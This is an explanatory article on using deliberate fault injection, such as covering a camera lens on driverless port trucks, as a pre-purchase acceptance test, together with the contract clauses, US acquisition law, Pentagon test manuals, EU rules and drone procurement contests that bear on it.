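# Fault injection as an acceptance test for autonomous systems before purchase

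## What a fault-injection acceptance test is

A fault-injection acceptance test takes place before a sale becomes final. Someone deliberately disturbs the product or its input, and the buyer decides from the product's behaviour whether to accept and pay for it. The product can be anything that acts with little human supervision, such as a driverless vehicle, a drone, a warehouse robot or a software agent that orders stock by calling other programs. The disturbance may be tape over a lens, a jammed satellite signal or a false reply from a database.

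For example, a port might be about to buy self-driving yard trucks, which carry containers between the quay cranes and the stacks. The trucks have driven the demonstration route without trouble. Before accepting them, the port asks the vendor to repeat the route with one camera covered.

The example is hypothetical, but ports do buy such trucks in quantity. Felixstowe's latest order will bring its driverless fleet to 100, according to trans.info's *Felixstowe to expand autonomous truck fleet to 100 units*, and the first agreement there followed a tender and on-site testing. Maritime Professional's *HPH Trust Unveils Hong Kong’s First Autonomous Truck Fleet* (2026) reports that Hong Kong's first autonomous trucks have no driver's cab and rely partly on binocular cameras. Nobody would be on board to notice a dirty lens. In Rotterdam, a planned fleet of 30 goes through acceptance tests first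 at the factory and then on site. According to Terberg Special Vehicles' *APM Terminals Maasvlakte II, Embotech and Terberg expand Automated Terminal Tractor fleet* (2026), the site tests of the first five trucks included driving in mixed traffic, manoeuvring in narrow lanes, changing lanes, reverse parking and endurance runs. None of these tests involved a degraded sensor, though the press release may not list every test.

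A pilot project at Wilhelmshaven came somewhat closer to fault injection. The truck passed tests for 18 use cases, and Container News' *Embotech and EUROGATE complete pilot of autonomous terminal truck* lists finding its position in areas without GPS as an achievement. But a designer can plan for places where reception is always poor, so operating there is a different test from cutting the signal mid-run while the truck is relying on it.

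### From fault to failure

Engineers who study dependable computers distinguish between faults, errors and failures. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, defines a failure as an event in which a system's service departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the cause of the error. In a purchase, the requirements define correct service, so a failure is behaviour of the whole product that breaks its requirements. A fault is a defect or disturbance in one part of the product or in its input.

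Fault injection means deliberately introducing a fault to observe how the system responds. An acceptance test determines whether the buyer takes the product and pays for it. Avižienis and colleagues treat this test as the boundary between the two phases of a system's life, development and use.

Suppose the port's testers put a black cover over the left front camera, and a parked trailer stands where only this camera and a laser scanner can see it. If the truck is reversing and steering by its rear sensors, the cover has no effect that matters inside the machine, so the fault is dormant. If the truck is driving forward, the fault becomes active. The software builds its picture of the yard from a black image, and the picture shows open road where the trailer stands. This false picture is the error, and it has not yet had any effect that a bystander could see.

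Several things can keep the error from becoming a failure. The laser scanner may detect the trailer, and the software may give its signal priority over the camera's. Engineers call such a spare source of information redundancy. The software may also detect that the image is black and slow the truck, stop it or call a remote operator. A product's fallback is what it does when it can no longer operate normally. Or the truck may turn onto another route before it reaches the trailer and never use the wrong part of its picture. Avižienis and colleagues point out that an error may cause no failure because the system never needs the wrong data or overwrites them in time. The truck hits the trailer only if none of this happens.

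One truck avoids a trailer because its scanner detects it. Another truck's scanner is not working, but it turns off before reaching the trailer. Both finish the run without incident, so a person at the roadside cannot tell which scanner works, but only the truck with the working scanner is likely to finish a longer route safely.

The cover can't cause a collision by itself, because an external fault can do harm only if the system already contains an internal fault that lets it through. Avižienis and colleagues call this internal fault a vulnerability. In the truck, it might be a missing check for black images. The port uses the cover to find out whether the truck has such a vulnerability.

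A truck that stops is harder to classify, because a specification may allow degraded modes, such as slow, limited or emergency service. If the port allows a truck with a blocked camera to stop and raise an alarm, stopping is not a failure. If the port requires the truck to clear the lane first, a truck that stops under a crane has failed, even if stopping there was safe for people nearby. The chain also continues upward, because one truck's failure is a fault in the input to the terminal, where a crane is now waiting for a container.

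The same chain applies to software agents. A false stock figure in a database reply is the fault. The error is the unchallenged figure in the agent's context, which is all the material the agent works from when it acts. If the agent checks a second record and drops the figure, no failure occurs, but ordering 4,000 unwanted pallets because of it would be a failure.

### The five parts of a test

A standard way to describe such experiments is the FARM scheme, used in *Fault Injection and Dependability Evaluation of Fault-Tolerant Systems* (Arlat, Costes and colleagues, 1993). It has four sets: the faults (F), the system activity that activates them (A), the readouts that testers collect (R) and the measures that they calculate from the readouts (M). For a purchase, it helps to separate the place of injection from the fault itself and to replace the measures with a verdict, which makes five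 parts.

| Part | What it settles | In the port's test |
|---|---|---|
| Fault | What changes, how severely, when and for how long | A black cover over the whole left front lens for 30 seconds |
| Task | What the product is doing when the fault strikes | Driving forward with a load towards a parked trailer |
| Place | Where the fault enters, between the outside world and the product's decision | On the outside of the lens |
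| Observation | What the testers record | Path, speed, distance to the trailer, alarms |
| Verdict | The rule that turns the record into a pass or a fail | No contact, and an alarm in the control room within two seconds |

A fault model is a precise description of the fault. *Robustness Testing of Autonomy Software*, by Hutchison, Zizyte and colleagues, describes tests of robots and unmanned vehicles whose fault models followed a template: for all messages of a given type on a given channel, between two given times, set one field to a chosen value. "Cover a camera" is much vaguer because it doesn't specify which camera, how much of the lens or for how long.

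The task matters because it determines whether the fault becomes active. When Arlat and colleagues measure how well a system handles errors, they class a run in which the fault stays inactive as non-significant. For example, the port learns very little by covering a side camera while the vehicle drives along an empty, straight stretch of road.

Testers could black out the image at the lens, in the cable or in the computer's memory. In *Fault Injection for Embedded Microprocessor-based Systems*, Benso, Rebaudengo and Sonza Reorda warn of intrusiveness, the effect of the testing apparatus on the system's behaviour. Extra code that blanks an image can also slow the computer down, so the truck being tested behaves slightly differently from one without that code. Covering the lens with a cloth avoids this problem because it adds no code.

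To observe a fault's effect, Benso and colleagues compare each disturbed run with a "golden run", the same program without the fault. Runs in a yard vary more than runs on a microprocessor, so the port would need several runs with the lens clear to learn how much the truck's path and speed normally vary. Benso and colleagues sort the outcomes into four classes: the fault has no effect on the output, a built-in check catches it, the program overruns its time limit, or the program finishes normally with wrong results. A port should worry most about the last class, which it can detect only if someone has recorded what the right result would have been.

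The pass/fail rule needs the same care. Arlat and colleagues give an example of a fail-safe property, which a run satisfies if the fault did not become active or if the system signalled an error. This rule is inadequate for buying trucks because it counts a dormant fault as a success. The port would have to add that only runs with an active fault count.

The natural measure over many runs is coverage, the probability that the desired response arrives within a time *t*. Arlat and colleagues estimate it as *N(t)/n*, where *n* is the number of runs and *N(t)* is the number in which the response arrived within *t*. If the alarm sounds within two seconds in 17 of 20 runs, the estimate is 0.85. This figure is conditional on a lens being blocked, so the port needs separate data on how often that happens. It also depends on how long the testers record, since an alarm that sounds after they stop looks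 the same as no alarm.

### Where the method comes from

Fault injection began with hardware. In the 1970s, engineers deliberately shorted connections on circuit boards to see how the computer responded, and later they built equipment to bombard chips with radiation. These tests mostly helped designers of fault-tolerant computers check their protective mechanisms. In *Fault injection for dependability validation*, Arlat, Aguera and colleagues (1990) injected physical faults into a hardware and software prototype. Similar experiments on Delta-4, a European design for fault-tolerant computer networks, tested the assumption that a broken unit stops sending data instead of sending wrong data. The results led to design changes late in development.

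With software, testers could inject faults more easily, by supplying invalid inputs. The Ballista project at Carnegie Mellon University called operating-system functions with awkward values, such as zero, the largest possible integer or a reference to a file that no longer existed. *Automated Robustness Testing of Off-the-Shelf Software Components* (Kropp, Koopman and Siewiorek, 1998) reports tests of 233 functions on ten operating systems. Depending on the system, between 42% and 63% of the functions had robustness problems. The operating systems were mature commercial products, and the testers needed no source code, only a description of each function's inputs. A function passed if it did not crash or hang.

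The Ballista paper states that developers could use the results to improve their products and that consumers could use them to compare competing ones. Someone who had not developed the product could now inject the fault, and a customer could benefit directly.

The crash-or-hang rule was too weak for machines that move, because a truck can drive on a wrong map without its software crashing or hanging. Over five years, Hutchison and colleagues, some of them Ballista veterans, applied the method to 17 robots, vehicles and robotics libraries. They altered messages inside the running system and also checked safety rules such as speed limits. They found a way to make one unmanned ground vehicle exceed its speed limit. They worked with the developers' systems and documentation, and the developers received the bug reports.

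Makers of cars and aircraft inject faults on test benches, often in hardware-in-the-loop tests, where the product's real computer runs while a simulator supplies its sensor signals. The safety standards IEC 61508, for electronic systems in general, and ISO 26262, for road vehicles, recommend fault injection as evidence that malfunctions will not make a system violate its safety requirements (Farooqui and Sangchoolie, 2023, *Towards Formal Fault Injection for Safety Assessment of Automated Systems*). The manufacturer's engineers inject the faults, but assessors outside the company also read the results, which puts them in a position a little like a buyer's.

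Companies that run internet services began to cause failures in their live systems on purpose, a practice called chaos engineering. The same company injects the fault, suffers the damage and makes the repair. Red teams are people or automated search programs that try to make a system fail as an adversary would, usually at the request of whoever must defend it. Farooqui and Sangchoolie follow Avižienis and colleagues in treating an attack as a human-made, malicious fault. A buyer can then describe mud on a lens and a deliberately blinded lens in the same terms, although the two faults have to be chosen in different ways.

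### Why a buyer's test is different

In most of this history, the people who injected faults wanted to see the system fail, because each failure pointed to a defect that someone could repair. Arlat and colleagues call this aim fault removal. They distinguish it from fault forecasting, which rates how well the protective mechanisms work in operation. They had engineers in mind for both, but a buyer's test is nearer to forecasting, because the port only needs to decide whether to take the truck and doesn't want to repair it.

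The choice of faults depends on the purpose of the test. A developer looking for defects can use any fault that exposes one, however odd. For an estimate with little bias, Arlat and colleagues recommend sampling both the faults and the system's activity from those expected in operation. At a port, that would mean testing with salt spray, grease and low sun as well as a neat black cover.

The larger change comes from the vendor. A developer's tester is there to provoke failures, but a vendor's engineer who provokes one in front of the customer may cost the company a sale. The vendor also knows the product far better than the port does, including which cameras the software uses on each stretch of road, where the laser scanner fills the gaps, and which faults its own team has rehearsed. If the port asks only for "one camera" to be disabled, the vendor can honestly comply by covering one that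 the truck does not need on that route. The fault then stays dormant and the truck drives normally. To prevent this, the port has to choose the camera and the moment itself, and it needs evidence that the fault became active. Some of that evidence will probably be in the vendor's own logs.

A repair also means something different in an acceptance test. When a developer's test exposes a defect, the engineers fix it and repeat the test to confirm the fix. A vendor can do the same after a failed acceptance run, but it now knows which fault will be injected. If the truck passes the second run, that confirms it can cope with a black cover on the left front camera, but it is much weaker evidence that the truck can cope with a covered right front camera or with mud.

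Buyers also have less access. Hutchison and colleagues needed message definitions, start-up sequences and safety requirements before they could generate any tests, and they took these from the system's documentation. A port has that documentation only if the vendor provides it. Covering a lens doesn't require it, which is a good reason to start there.

A vendor who objects to a test is not necessarily hiding something, because the specification itself can be wrong. Avižienis and colleagues note that a specification can leave out a class of faults that will occur, or demand more than anyone needs. Their example of the second is the Advanced Automation System, a project to modernise American air traffic control. Its original requirements allowed 3 seconds of complete outage a year, and the new contract of 1994 allowed 5 minutes. They put the waste from the project's failure at $1.5 billion.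 A vendor who argues that no truck should have to keep full speed with a camera covered may well be right, and the port benefits from hearing the argument before the run, while it can still change the requirement.

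## How the test becomes a condition of purchase

The port can insist on covering a camera only if its contract gives it that right. The US Federal Emergency Management Agency lacked a similar right when it bought AI software to help write disaster plans. To meet its deadlines, it ordered under an existing contract that limited the terms it could add, so it could not require the vendor to test the software after the award. The case comes from *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), in which the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, examined 13 federal purchases.

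Another of the 13 was Maven, a military programme that uses AI to find possible targets in images. The Pentagon wanted the technology quickly and first funded it without well-defined requirements. Officials then could not hold vendors accountable for their weekly deliveries. They now add metrics and performance requirements before awarding follow-on contracts.

### A sample clause for the yard trucks

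The hypothetical port could use a clause like the one below. The figures are examples, and the port would fill in the blanks according to how much certainty it wants.

> **Blocked-camera test**
>
> 1. The vendor shall present one truck at the terminal, with the hardware and software versions listed in Annex A.
> 2. The port's tester shall cover the lens of one outward-facing camera for 30 seconds while the loaded truck drives at 15 km/h or faster towards a dummy trailer. The port shall choose the camera and the moment and need not announce them.
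> 3. A run counts only if the logs show that the driving software was using the camera when it was covered.
> 4. In a run that counts, the truck passes if it touches nothing, raises an alarm in the control room within two seconds and does not stop in a crane lane marked in Annex B.
> 5. The vendor shall hand over the complete logs within 24 hours, in a format the port can read. The port may share the results with its insurer and with other terminals.
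> 6. The port shall pay for the first series of [number] runs. The vendor shall pay for any series that follows a failed one.
> 7. If the truck fails more than [number] runs, the port may reject it, or may allow one correction and then repeat the series with any camera.
> 8. The port shall withhold 20% of the price until it accepts the truck in writing.
> 9. After any change listed in Annex C, the port may repeat the test before the changed truck returns to service.

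The versions listed in Annex A tie the test result to one particular product. Without them, the vendor could bring a truck with an extra laser scanner to the test and then deliver trucks that lack it.

The clause describes the fault and the task in numbers because nobody could tell whether a test run had broken a promise such as "robust to sensor failure". The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) lists subjective and untestable requirements among the common difficulties with autonomous systems. At 15 km/h, a truck travels about 4 metres a second. If it doesn't slow down, it travels about 125 metres with the lens covered, including about 8 metres before the alarm is due. The truck could therefore hit something even if the alarm is on time, so the clause also forbids contact. It sets a minimum speed so that the vendor can't pass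 by having the truck creep through the test, and it requires a load because a loaded truck takes longer to stop.

The port's own tester covers the camera lens, although the vendor's engineers know the truck and could do it more cheaply. If the vendor therefore insists on running the test itself, the port can still choose which camera to cover and when, and send someone to watch.

The clause specifies the kind of fault, how long it will last and how fast the truck will be going, because the vendor can't price a promise to survive anything. The port withholds only which camera will be affected and when. If the truck has eight outward-facing cameras, the vendor has eight cases to prepare for, which is a reasonable amount of work.

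The port needs the vendor's logs to decide which runs count. Vendors may resist handing them over because logs can reveal how their software works. In that case the port could accept a shorter extract showing which sensors the software was using and when it detected the fault, or let an outside laboratory read the full logs in confidence. The right to share results also has to be in the contract. FEMA did not get the necessary data rights when it bought an AI product that assesses storm and flood damage from aerial images, and its officials told GAO that they could not share the results with federal and state partners.

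The vendor pays for repeat runs, which gives it a reason to test the system with a few camera lenses covered in its own yard before it comes to the port. It will probably raise its price to account for the risk. If a run doesn't count because the port's tester chose a camera that was not in use, the port should pay for that run, because the vendor could fairly object to paying for it.

After a failure, the vendor may make one correction. The port may choose a different camera for the second series, in case the repair works for only one lens. The withheld 20% gives the vendor a reason to finish the repair. A port with a better estimate of repair costs should base the withheld amount on that instead of using a round figure.

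### What acceptance does in law

Signing changes the port's legal position. US federal purchasing rules show how, although a private port would follow ordinary commercial law and the details differ by country. The federal rules are in Part 46 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), which the government has been rewriting since 2025. The new text, *FAR Overhaul*, defines acceptance as the act by which an authorised official takes ownership of goods for the government or approves services. By accepting, the official also acknowledges that the goods or services conform to the contract.

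The Department of Defense's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 46* has required defence buyers to use the rewritten text since 1 February 2026. The wording may still change because the formal rulemaking is not finished. According to the law firm Wiley's *FAR Overhaul Rulemaking*, the government published proposed rules in June and September 2026 and planned a last set for later in the year.

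An agency ordinarily inspects goods before accepting them, and inspection includes testing. Contracts generally require the vendor to inspect its goods before offering them, but they can reserve some tests for the government, including unusual environmental tests and simulated service tests that need equipment a supplier's plant would not normally have. They can also require first-article testing, in which the vendor submits an early unit for approval before making the rest. A port buying 30 trucks could test the first one with its cameras covered and let the vendor build the other 29 only after it passes.

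If the goods don't conform, the contracting officer should reject them. The vendor ordinarily gets a chance to correct or replace them within the delivery schedule at no extra cost to the government. The government can also charge the vendor for the retest. The officer must give prompt notice of rejection, because the law may treat a long silence as acceptance. If the port keeps using the trucks to move containers for weeks without acting on the test results, the vendor could argue that the port has already accepted them.

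Defects also differ in severity. *FAR Overhaul* defines a critical nonconformance as one likely to endanger people or to prevent an agency from performing a vital mission. An officer may accept goods with such a defect only in special circumstances, such as urgency, and needs technical advice that the item is safe and will do its job. The officer must also negotiate a lower price or some other compensation. Under conditional acceptance, the vendor promises to correct the goods by a given date, and the government generally withholds at least enough money to cover the estimated cost of the correction and the related profit. A port could conditionally accept a truck that stops safely but raises its alarm after three seconds instead of two, but it would be a bad idea to do this with a truck that hit the dummy trailer.

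After acceptance, the buyer has fewer remedies. Under a federal fixed-price supply contract, acceptance is final except for hidden defects, fraud, gross mistakes that amount to fraud, and anything else the contract reserves. The government can refuse nonconforming goods before acceptance, but afterwards it has to show that one of these exceptions applies before it can demand correction or replacement at no increase in price. The rule protects the vendor from a buyer who uses a truck for three years and then rejects it over a defect that was obvious on the first day.

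Suppose the truck's software has no check for black images. If the port never covered a lens and a truck later hits a trailer, the port will argue that the defect was hidden. The vendor can answer that covering the lens with a cloth would have revealed it. If the port did run the test but nobody noticed before signing that the alarm was missing from the logs, its position is probably worse, because it already had the evidence. A port that obtains logs should have someone read them before it accepts the trucks.

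A warranty can extend the vendor's responsibility by giving the buyer a right to have defects corrected for a stated period after acceptance. Federal officials don't have to ask for one. They weigh its cost against several factors, including the difficulty of finding defects beforehand, and the vendor may charge less for a warranty if the government inspects less. A port might accept less inspection of tyres in return for a cheaper warranty, but doing the same with cameras would be risky because the warranty covers a repair only after the defect has appeared, perhaps in a collision.

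One federal rule makes a buyer's test less likely. When agencies buy commercial products, they must rely on the vendor's existing quality system instead of doing their own inspection and testing before the vendor offers the goods for acceptance, unless the market customarily allows inspection during production. GAO notes that agencies must also buy commercial products where they can. But the rule applies only before the goods are offered, and no contract may bar the government from inspecting. An agency can therefore still test a system by covering a camera between offer and acceptance, if the contract includes that requirement.

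### The Pentagon's test manual

The US Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) deals most directly with bad input among the public instruments that bear on such purchases. It took effect on 9 December 2024 and governs two kinds of test for AI-enabled and autonomous systems. Operational tests examine whether a system works in the conditions of its use, and live-fire tests examine how well it survives attack and how lethal it is.

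The manual distinguishes four sets of data. Developers train a model on one set, tune it on another, and share a third with the testers so that both sides measure the model in the same way. The fourth is the independent test dataset, which must share no examples with the others and which testers must not show to the developers. It has to represent operational use and "allow for the potential for spurious or erroneous inputs". It also has to contain examples unlike the training data, to show whether the model copes with changing conditions. For the yard trucks, this dataset might be recordings from the terminal that the vendor never sees, some with black frames and some with false distance readings.

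A test on recordings shows how a model responds to a black image, but not whether the truck stops in time. The manual therefore also calls for tests of the model inside the complete system, including an evaluation of the consequences of errors. Testers must use simulation to explore failure states and degraded conditions safely. Live-fire tests must include attempts to deceive the AI and to poison its data by tampering with the examples developers use to train or test it.

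The manual requires tests under bad input, but it sets no minimum share of erroneous inputs, no severity level and no pass mark. A test team could arguably comply with a few dozen corrupted images. Each programme has to set these figures in its own plan. *Test and Evaluation Master Plan (TEMP)*, a guide from the Pentagon's Defense Acquisition University, lists what such a plan must contain, including test metrics, criteria for starting and finishing each phase, and the funding source. The guide also recommends stressing some systems beyond their normal operating limits.

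On contracts, the manual has test organisations work with the programme manager to obtain several kinds of access:

- to the developer's computing environment, its training and validation data, its models and its training methods, in enough detail to check the developer's own results
- to its documents on safety, software and hardware assurance, and mission performance
- to software emulations and descriptions of the interfaces

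The port could hardly expect to get everything on the list, but the interface descriptions would let it inject a false message as well as cover a lens. The list is open-ended and includes nothing about price or what happens after a failure. If a programme wants a failed test to cost the vendor money, it has to rely on the purchasing rules and the individual contract.

The manual also does not apply to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, or to generative AI, which produces text, images or other content, although its instructions for test plans mention hallucinations, a familiar problem of generative models. The Department promised to update the manual when test procedures for these had matured. Until then it excludes much of current AI, since today's software agents mostly run on generative models and many robots learn to move through reinforcement learning.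 The manual covers a drone that recognises vehicles with a conventional image classifier, but probably not an agent that orders spare parts by calling other programs.

The autonomous systems guidebook of September 2025 has a different scope from the manual. It covers developmental testing, which takes place before a system is finished, and its guidance is advisory, while the manual's is mandatory. It applies to systems that act physically and make decisions using machine learning, including reinforcement learning and generative AI, or complex programmed rules. It has separate sections on failure paths, adversarial testing and testing after acceptance. It excludes business systems that don't act physically, so it doesn't cover the agent that orders spare parts either. Another guidebook, the Department of Defense's *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), recommends testing alongside development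 to avoid costly rework.

The manual was still in force in mid-2026. The official list, *DoW Issuances* from the renamed Department of War, included changes to other manuals as late as 10 July 2026 but none to this one. The manual's parent instruction, 5000.98, had no replacement in DAU's *Policies and Guides Change Log*, whose latest entry is from April 2026. Changes may be coming, though, because in March 2026 the Pentagon was planning to revise its weapons-testing policies after GAO recommended that testers have a say in acquisition strategies from the start.

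Rules also need people to apply them. In February 2026, the oversight list of the Pentagon's independent test office included only 15 of about 110 active efforts on the department's fast track for new weapons, according to Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). Eisner (2026) reports in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* that officials admitted projects with AI do not always closely follow the department's own AI guidelines.

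### Civilian rules

No civilian instrument in this group requires a buyer to degrade a product's input before accepting it. US federal agencies follow the Office of Management and Budget's April 2025 memorandum M-25-22. As GAO summarises it, agencies should test AI products before awarding a contract and monitor them throughout their use. For independent evaluations, they should use data that the vendor cannot see and that resembles the data in actual use as closely as possible. A buyer could reasonably include images from dirty lenses, since real trucks will have them, but it could also collect all its data with clean lenses on a sunny day and still appear to follow the advice.

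The European Union's model clauses for public buyers of AI come in a full version for high-risk systems and a lighter one for others. They draw on the EU's AI Act, which requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies within the system or its surroundings. This requirement is closer to fault injection than a general promise of robustness because it mentions faults explicitly, but it still describes a property of the product and leaves the buyer to work out how to test it. The port could attach its blocked-camera test as an annex.

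IEEE 3119, a standard for buying AI and automated decision systems, mainly covers the purchasing process, from defining the problem and evaluating vendors and products to writing the contract and monitoring it afterwards. It can help a buyer remember to ask about failures at the right moment, but the buyer still has to choose which faults to inject.

Banks in the EU face a stricter regime under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025. Supervisors select the more important financial firms, which must run a threat-led penetration test at least every three years on the live systems that support their critical functions. In these tests, a red team imitates real attackers. If a software supplier supports one of these functions, its contract must oblige it to take part and cooperate, so it agrees at the time of sale to later test attacks on its product.

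DORA's attack tests usually come after the purchase, so they don't decide whether the bank takes the product. They also imitate attackers, who have little reason to reproduce a cloudy lens or a database that returns last week's figures. Still, the duty to cooperate stops a supplier that has already signed from refusing to open its system to testers, and the port needs the same protection. A bank buying a software agent could use the same wording to require a test with false database replies before acceptance.

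### Updates after acceptance

The port accepts a truck running particular software, but the vendor can replace that software overnight. This raises the question of how much the software can change before the truck needs to be tested again.

A new version number is a poor guide to whether the software behaves differently. The vendor might correct a spelling mistake on the control-room display and call the result version 5, or retrain the model that recognises trailers and call it version 4.2. According to the Department of Defense manual, training the same kind of model twice on the same data can produce two different models, so a retrained model is a new one even if its data and code have not changed. The manual also notes that compressing a model or converting it for other hardware may change how it behaves. A vendor that moves its software to a cheaper computer might therefore alter the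 truck's response to a black image without changing the program.

Changes outside the product can also call for a new test. Under the manual, programme managers must set the criteria for further tests after a system enters service, and the test strategy must include a plan for spotting changes in the design or the environment that may require them. The officials who ran FEMA's damage-assessment software expected it to make mistakes on images from regions outside its training data. A truck that passed its test among yellow cranes on dry concrete may need another before it works at night in a newly built block.

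Annex C of the port's contract could therefore list these changes:

- adding, moving, removing or replacing a sensor
- retraining, compressing or replacing any model that interprets sensor data
- altering the rules by which the truck slows down, stops or calls an operator
- moving the driving software to a different computer
- extending the operating conditions, for example to night work or another part of the terminal

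Vendors can fairly object that they update their software every few weeks and can't bring a truck and a dummy trailer to the port each time. A contract can divide the testing between the vendor and the port. For every release, the vendor replays recorded drives with some images blanked out and sends the port the results. The port repeats the yard test only after a change listed in Annex C, and perhaps once a year as well, because many small changes can add up to a large one. The vendor should give the port the full list of changes, so that it doesn't decide alone which ones are minor.

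Security repairs need an exception. Delaying one for a week of yard tests could leave the whole fleet open to attack, so the contract might let the vendor install it at once and require the test within 30 days. The port should also be able to return to the previous version if the test fails. Under the manual, test organisations support a similar ability in fielded systems to revert to earlier versions or safer modes when problems appear.

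Software agents are harder to hold to the version that was tested, because many run on the vendor's computers and the buyer never receives a copy. The vendor can change the underlying model, and the buyer may notice only when the agent starts ordering differently. Software can also come with features the buyer didn't request, as the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the US government, found when it acquired software for tracking building maintenance that included a chatbot. A contract can require the vendor to give notice before changing the model and to keep the old model available until the new one has passed the buyer's test, in which the agent receives false replies.

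Most of the AI contracts GAO examined were for services. This gives buyers some advantage, because they approve and pay for a service in stages and can make each renewal depend on a new test.

### Small buyers

This works only if the buyer can write such terms and the vendor will sign them. Officials at all five departments and agencies that GAO interviewed reported limited access to experts such as data scientists and software engineers. At the Department of Veterans Affairs, officials buying software to help decide benefit claims struggled to set good criteria for choosing a vendor because they lacked technical expertise. A much smaller buyer, such as a harbour authority that wants two trucks, will have more difficulty.

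The objection is weaker for simple faults. Anyone can cover a lens, start a stopwatch and see whether a truck touches a foam trailer. Reading the logs, choosing less obvious faults and injecting false messages require specialist knowledge, which the buyer can hire from an independent laboratory. US federal rules already let vendors run required tests in any outside laboratory the government finds acceptable. The port should choose the laboratory, or at least approve it, and the laboratory should report to both sides. If the vendor alone chooses and pays the laboratory, it has a commercial reason to be lenient.

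Buyers can also share the work of testing. According to GAO, GSA runs a battery of performance and reliability tests on leading AI models for USAi, a platform that many agencies use, so that each agency does not have to build its own. Under DORA, if an attack test for one bank could disrupt a supplier's other customers, several financial firms can agree to a pooled test of that supplier, directed by one of them. Ten small ports could split the bill for one laboratory to test a popular truck model by covering every camera on it.

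Shared tests have limits. Officials at the National Institute of Standards and Technology told GAO that well-defined, universal AI tests do not exist yet because the products vary so much. A laboratory also can't reproduce every port's crane lanes, floodlights and salt spray. Sharing also requires someone to record what buyers learn. GAO found that four large departments and agencies were not systematically collecting lessons from buying AI, including useful contract terms on testing, but all four agreed to start.

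A small port could sensibly rely on the laboratory's results for the truck model in general and spend its own money on a day of test runs at the places where a mistake would do the most harm.

Bargaining power is harder to get. The US Army could reject a vendor's proposal of around $300,000 per vehicle per year for AI licences and look for something cheaper. A port that wants two trucks lacks that power, and a vendor with a full order book may decline the test. The port can join a larger buyer's tender, or start as Maven did, with small contracts to several vendors before committing to one. If every vendor refuses the test, the port can ask for a short paid trial and block the lenses itself before it agrees to buy anything.

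## Drone and ship contracts that already depend on such tests

The Pentagon has bargaining power that a small buyer, such as a port with two trucks, lacks. Through its Drone Dominance Program, it plans to spend $1.1 billion on small attack drones in four phases, and in each phase it uses a flying contest called a Gauntlet to decide which companies get orders. In the offshore oil industry, shipowners have for decades tested ships that hold position by computer by deliberately making their thrusters, sensors and generators fail. Oil companies commonly ask for the results before they hire a ship.

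Each drone is built to carry a warhead and destroy itself when it hits a person, a vehicle or a building. Soldiers steer most of them by live video, so the contests mostly test a person and a machine together. Some designs are partly autonomous. *Neros, Perennial Autonomy lead in Pentagon’s drone competition* (Terrill, 2026) describes a drone from the Californian company Neros that can fly itself to a target once the operator has selected it. This ability matters most under jamming, when a hostile transmitter drowns out the radio link and the drone has to finish the flight without its pilot.

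### Gauntlet I, without jamming

The first Gauntlet took place at Fort Benning, Georgia, in February and March 2026, with drones from about 25 companies. According to Defense Daily's *Drone Dominance Program Round Two Likely To Include More Complex Missions*, the drones had to find stationary targets at 2.5, 5, 7.5 and 10 kilometres in a "non-jamming environment", and one more target in an urban setting. An optional night strike did not affect the ranking. Soldiers flew the drones, and UAS Vision's *British Company Tops Leaderboard for Pentagon’s Drone Dominance Program* reports that their opinions counted towards the score, so a capable drone that was hard to control could lose to a simpler one.

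Only 24% of the drones reached 10 kilometres, even on a clear radio channel, according to officials quoted in *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program* (Harper, 2026). That makes it easier to defend leaving jamming out of the first contest, because jamming a drone that can't reach the target in clear conditions would reveal little about its resistance. The programme's leaders had also told the Senate that counter-drone measures would increase with each phase, according to *The American Small Drone Industrial Base* (West and Metz, 2026).

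Eleven companies won orders, which the War Department's *Drone Dominance Program Receives First Order, Gauntlet II Gets Underway* puts at 30,000 drones in total. But on 25 August the programme's tracking page showed 22,320 drones ordered and 13,440 delivered, according to Roblin (2026) in *Component Shortages Slow FPV Deliveries From Drone Dominance Gauntlet 1 Winners*. Three companies had delivered their full orders.

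The contest decided which companies could sell to the Pentagon, but each batch of drones still had to pass a separate inspection before the Pentagon would accept it. All the drones that Skycutter, ModalAI and Ukrainian Defense Drones had delivered were still marked as awaiting inspection. Roblin could not tell whether inspectors had found problems with components or the paperwork was slow.

### How Gauntlet II worked

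The Pentagon published its terms for the second phase in S2MARTS's *Request for Solutions (RFS) in support of Drone Dominance Program* (2026). The Pentagon orders prototypes through S2MARTS. Most of the ordinary federal purchasing rules don't apply to these orders, so the agreement itself has to state what the vendor must deliver and what happens if it doesn't.

The document describes two missions. Long-range drones attack targets 5 to 20 kilometres away, beyond the pilot's line of sight. Close-quarters drones work within 2 kilometres, including inside buildings, trenches and tunnels. After a paper application, each vendor had to get through three stages:

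1. **Qualifier.** In June, at Camp Grayling in Michigan, the vendors' own pilots flew the drones through test lanes of increasing difficulty. Each vendor paid its own costs and brought at least 20 drones that it would not get back.
2. **Production test.** The companies that did best received a paid order for 120 drones, due two weeks before the final.
3. **Final.** Soldiers flew the delivered drones at Fort Carson, Colorado, in missions that the vendors had not seen in full.

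Inside Unmanned Systems' *19 Companies Out of 49 Contenders Qualify For Drone Dominance Gauntlet 2* reports that 49 companies entered the qualifier with 79 designs. Nineteen companies went on to the final, and nine of them placed high enough to earn an order.

The production test, like the list of versions in the port's contract, makes it harder for a vendor to show one product and deliver another. At Fort Carson, the soldiers trained with and flew drones from the batch of 120, which the vendor had to produce by a deadline. Those drones are better evidence of what the vendor will deliver than a hand-picked prototype, though drone number 5,000 still may not match drone number 50.

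The change of pilots matters for a similar reason. A vendor's pilot may have hundreds of hours on one design and can hold the course from habit when the picture breaks up for half a second, but a newly trained soldier may hit a wall. Under the request, soldiers would get about three days of training (Gauntlet I allowed two hours, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Gauntlet Phase II*), and vendors should not expect any contact with them during the missions. The results should therefore be closer to what an army unit would get. But they also depend on the soldiers, so a drone with an excellent radio could lose points because its controls are confusing.

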